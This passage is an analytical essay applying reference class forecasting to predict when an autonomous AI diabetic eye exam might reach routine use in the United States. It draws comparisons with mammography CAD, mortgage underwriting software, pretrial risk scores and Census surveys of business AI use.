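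*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) retells Kahneman's own example. He was on a team writing a new school curriculum, and its members guessed they would finish in 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's one curriculum expert how similar teams had done. About 40 per cent had given up, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight. The expert's answer included both parts of a base rate, the chance of finishing and the time it takes, but nobody, including the expert, had used them before Kahneman asked.

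Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies cost overruns in large construction projects, developed this into a procedure. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their results, and then decides where the new project falls in it. The five-step version in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) also corrects the forecaster's own guess, which can be written as a formula:

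corrected forecast = class average + r × (guess − class average)

Here r runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well such guesses have predicted results in the past. If tools in a class took ten years on average, a hospital manager guesses four years for a new one, and r is 0.3, the corrected forecast is 10 + 0.3 × (4 − 10), or 8.2 years.

Any further adjustment can reintroduce the optimism, so *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) advises adjusting only on strong evidence that the new project differs from the old ones. The method has spread through public planning, but Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues note in *Reference class forecasting* that its validity and limits are still in question.

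### Several classes fit one case

The weak point of the forecast is the choice of reference class. The AI eye exam for people with diabetes can be grouped with AI tools that have billing codes, new devices that needed Medicare coverage, other ways of photographing the retina, or software that Medicare pays for per use.

Suppose a forecaster had picked the last of these in January 2021, when the exam's billing code took effect. The obvious precedent was mammography CAD, which reached routine use about four years after Medicare began paying roughly $20 per use. The payment for the eye exam was about to be more than twice that, so the forecaster would have predicted routine use by early 2025. The exam was still far from routine use by then.

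Calling the eye exam "weakly paid" and CAD "well paid" is easy now that we know how both cases turned out. The distinction would have been less clear at the time.

### A forecast for diabetic eye screening

Even with that warning, the eye exam is still the best example because it has a known start and some counts of use. The question is when an autonomous program will make the first reading in half of the yearly eye screenings due for Americans with diabetes. About 38 million Americans have diabetes, so half is roughly 19 million readings a year. Some already see a specialist for eye disease and need no screening, which lowers the target a little.

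Three classes give three answers. Because each is small, the chances below use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

chance = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

Without the extra cases, the estimated chance for a class with no successes would be zero, which is too certain a conclusion to draw from a handful of tools.

The paid or mandated class contains tools that a national body required or paid for generously. Of its four members, the MELD liver score, mammography CAD and electronic records (counted by hospitals) reached the halfway mark within about four years of the decision. The fourth, England's chest-scan software, had not done so three years after its fund began. Adding one success and one failure to three out of four gives 4/6, or 67 per cent. If Congress or Medicare made eye screening by AI compulsory or clearly profitable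 in 2028, the record of this class suggests it would reach routine use in about 2032.

The eye exam belongs to the cleared but weakly paid class, along with the 15 other AI uses that had American billing codes by 2023, none of which was known to be in routine use. England's stroke software is the only success in the class. That makes 1 success out of 17, which gives a chance of 2/19, or 10.5 per cent. Most of the codes were new, so the true chance over ten more years could be higher. But even if use of the eye exam had begun growing at CAD's rate in mid-2023, from about 0.1 per cent, it would not reach half until about 2035.

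The unregulated class covers tools that needed neither clearance nor a billing code. In the United States, neither the Ottawa ankle rules nor Epic's sepsis model was used in half of cases at the last count. AI scribes will probably reach that level. In mid-2025 they drafted at most about a fifth of the notes in Epic hospitals, and perhaps only a tenth. If their use grows as fast as doctors' use of AI did in the American Medical Association's surveys, their share of visits will pass half between 2027 and 2029, four to six years after they went on sale. Counting scribes as a success gives one success in three, and an estimated chance of 2/5, or 40 per cent.

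This last class fits the eye exam badly today, because software that makes a diagnosis from an image needs regulatory clearance. It would fit if clinics or patients started showing retinal photographs to general chatbots, or if regulators stopped objecting.

| Class | Reached routine use | Chance for the eye exam by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid or mandated | 3 of 4 | 67% |
| Cleared but weakly paid | 1 of 17 | 10.5% |
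| Unregulated | 1 of 3 | 40% |

To combine the rates, the forecaster weights each class by the chance that it will describe the eye exam over the next few years, then adds the weighted rates. With weights of 20, 60 and 20 per cent, the sum is 0.20 × 67 + 0.60 × 10.5 + 0.20 × 40, or about 28 per cent.

| Paid or mandated | Weakly paid | Unregulated | Chance by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 28% |
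| 10% | 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 42% |
| 10% | 40% | 50% | 31% |

The first row is the easiest to defend because the exam has been in the middle class for more than eight years since clearance, and nobody has yet announced a decision that would move it out. Every row stays below 50 per cent, so on these weights the halfway mark is more likely to come after 2036 than before, if at all.

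Moving ten points of weight from the weakly paid class to the paid class adds nearly six points to the forecast, while moving them to the unregulated class adds only three. The forecast therefore depends heavily on a guess about what Medicare and Congress will do, and much less on how good the software becomes.

The arithmetic is less precise than it looks. One more failure in the paid class would cut its rate from 67 to 57 per cent. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* also acknowledges that the outside view can miss extreme outcomes without precedent. If AI comes to do most of the work of a clinic, as one side in the dispute over its speed expects, none of the three classes is a good guide.

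### Two forecasts that missed

The most famous forecast in this field was too optimistic about timing. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. The New Republic's fuller quotation includes the hedge "it might be 10 years".

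Ten years have passed since the prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in Fortune. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff in Rochester, Minnesota, grew by 55 per cent after 2016, to 400. Mayo is only one rich hospital, but the American College of Radiology also expects the national supply of radiologists to grow by 26 per cent over 30 years.

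Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the room, argues that Hinton had the expertise to predict that AI would take over the diagnostic task, but that his advice to stop training doctors depended on many things outside that expertise. Hinton has since admitted that he was too quick and had looked too narrowly at image analysis, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. He still thinks the direction was right, with AI making radiologists more efficient and accurate instead of replacing them.

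An outside view was available in 2016. By then nine in ten digital mammography centres had CAD, and radiologists were still reading every mammogram.

Forecasts have also underestimated how quickly hospitals would adopt AI. In a 2024 survey, 31.5 per cent of American hospitals had generative AI built into their record system and another 24.7 per cent planned to add it within a year. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* concluded from this that about half would have it by the end of 2025. The 2025 figure was 77 per cent. Broader wording may explain part of the difference, but probably not 20 points.

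Plans are a better guide when they cover the whole economy. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organisation, compared the AI plans American businesses reported to the Census Bureau with their actual use six months later, and found that the two matched closely. In November 2025, 17.3 per cent of businesses used AI, and their answers implied a rise of about 4 points in six months. By the following May, use had risen 3.3 points to 20.6 per cent.

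Hinton's forecast and the hospital forecast were wrong for different reasons. Hinton inferred how many doctors a country would need from what a program could do. The hospital forecast was based on managers' existing plans, although doctors were starting to ask for the product. A forecast of scribe adoption based on the record of cleared devices would have been further off.

### Mortgages and bail

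Two other fields where a wrong decision can do serious harm have usable records of adoption. American mortgage lenders have used software to approve loans since the mid-1990s. Most sell their loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that set the standards those loans must meet. Freddie Mac began a pilot of its program, Loan Prospector, in 1994 and released it in 1995, and Fannie Mae followed a similar timetable.

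Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*, trace what happened next.

| Date | Share of loans that went through the two systems |
|---|---|
| First half of 1997 | Under 25% of eligible loans |
| 2000 | 56% of the loans Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought |
| 2001 | Just over 60% of the loans they bought |
| 2023 | About two-thirds of all new mortgages |

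Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006) puts the share of home mortgages underwritten with software, including lenders' own systems, at about two-thirds by 2002. The software therefore reached routine use about five years after its release.

Lenders' complaints in those years would be familiar to a hospital manager. An approval cost around $400 in 1995, the programs did not connect well to lenders' other systems, and staff needed training. Neither company accepted the other's approvals, so a lender who wanted to compare the two had to pay twice. Use jumped in 1998, when falling interest rates caused a surge in refinancing applications and lenders could not hire underwriters fast enough.

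Lenders also had a strong reason to persevere, because an "accept" from Loan Prospector meant that a loan met the buyer's standard. A "caution" sent the loan to a human underwriter. The AI eye exam sorts patients in much the same way, but a clinic gains far less from a clear result than a lender did from an approval. On the reported figures, Freddie Mac was also too optimistic. It expected use to settle at 80 to 85 per cent, but it settled just above 60 per cent, not counting loans approved on other systems.

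The software cut the time from application to closing by only about four days. The new lending rules built into it had a larger effect, letting people borrow more against the same income and pushing up house prices.

American courts moved much more slowly. A pretrial risk score estimates whether a defendant released before trial will miss court or be arrested again. The idea goes back at least to 1961, when the Manhattan Bail Project in New York began scoring defendants on their ties to the community. Nearly six decades later, in 2019, Lattimore, Tueller and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of counties with at least 25,000 people for *The Prevalence of Local Criminal Justice Practices*. They found that 48 per cent had some form of pretrial risk assessment, counting a county if at least one official who replied reported the practice.

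Large counties were further along in adopting these scores, so the share is higher when measured by population. *National Tools*, a guide to the scores, estimates that more than 60 per cent of Americans live in a jurisdiction that uses one. The Pretrial Justice Institute's *Scan of Pretrial Practices* (2019) found that two out of three of its 91 jurisdictions used one, though these were not a random sample.

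None of these figures counts defendants, and a judge can ignore the score. In the institute's scan, half of the counties used the score to set the amount of bail money and nearly three-quarters used it to decide whether to release or detain someone, though the tools are meant for neither. There is also little evidence of benefit. The Appeal reports that only nine jurisdictions in one project's interviews said their pretrial jail population had fallen after they adopted a score, and about two-thirds weren't tracking that population.

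The mortgage and bail records resemble the fastest and slowest medical cases. Two dominant buyers could set the terms for every mortgage lender, much as the transplant network did for liver surgeons. Bail decisions are spread over thousands of local courts with no common payer, so pretrial scores are closer to the ankle rules. Adding mortgage software to the paid or mandated class as a success raises that class's chance to 71 per cent, and adding pretrial scores to the unregulated class as a failure lowers its chance to 33 per cent. With the first set of weights, the eye exam forecast falls from 28 to 27 per cent. Two cases chosen because they are well known can't confirm the medical rates, but they give no reason to think medicine is unusual.

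### Health care against other businesses

The U.S. Census Bureau's figures show a similar pattern for AI in general. Every two weeks it asks a large sample of American businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) covers the surveys up to 3 May, when 19.8 per cent of businesses said yes. The share was 39.7 per cent in information, 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance, and around 14 per cent in retail.

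The Bureau's article gives no figure for health care, but there is one in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by a consultant who republishes the Bureau's table.

| Two weeks ending | Health care and social assistance | All businesses |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 | 18.1% | 17.3% |
| 19 April 2026 | 21.9% | 19.8% |
| 4 October 2026 | 27.6% | 24.6% |
| 1 November 2026 | 25.3% | 25.0% |

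The April row comes from the survey that closed on 3 May. The survey's wording changed before the last row, so the apparent fall in health care since early October may not be real. Simon Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explains that an executive order made the Bureau ask about "Super Intelligence or SI" from 19 October. In November 2025, the Bureau had also widened the question from producing goods or services to any business function, which is why figures from before then are much lower.

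Health care is therefore about level with the rest of the economy. Goldschlag puts the standard error of sector figures at 1 to 3 points, so November's gap of 0.3 points is within sampling error. TechTarget's *Healthcare AI adoption lags behind other sectors* reports a study, based on the older question, that found health care behind information and finance up to May 2025, and it still trails both.

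These figures are shares of businesses, most of them small, and the sector includes child care. A dentist who uses a chatbot to write adverts counts the same as a hospital group with an AI scribe in every clinic. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18 per cent of firms across the economy used AI last winter, but those firms employed 32 per cent of workers. Health workers report less use of AI at work than people in other jobs, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (2026), which draws on another Census survey. So the sector is not slow to try AI somewhere in the business, and the long lags are in particular uses, such as reading a retina without a doctor.

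### Events that should move the forecast

Payment would matter most for the eye exam. If Medicare raised its fee well above the cost of the camera and staff time, or paid community health centres for the exam on top of their flat rate per visit, the weight on the paid class should rise sharply. Weights of 70, 20 and 10 per cent would give a 53 per cent chance by the end of 2036. A quality rule that cost health plans a substantial amount for every missed screening would have a similar effect.

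The forecast should shift less if a regulator accepts general models. If the FDA cleared a general model to read retinal images, or allowed such models to do so without clearance, the unregulated class would become a better fit. But even with half the weight on that class, the chance is only about 31 per cent.

New liability rules would probably affect adoption of the eye exam least, because its maker already accepts liability for the result. They matter more for general chatbots, whose makers usually promise nothing about a diagnosis. A law that made those companies liable could speed adoption by giving clinics the confidence to rely on a chatbot, or slow it by leading companies to withdraw the diagnostic feature.

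The number of exams is the most useful check on the forecast. To reach more than half of Americans with diabetes by the end of 2036 at CAD's growth rate, the exam would have to reach 1 per cent of them by late 2028 and 5 per cent by late 2031. If it is still at a fraction of 1 per cent in 2029, the forecaster should put nearly all the weight on the weakly paid class, whatever the software can do by then.
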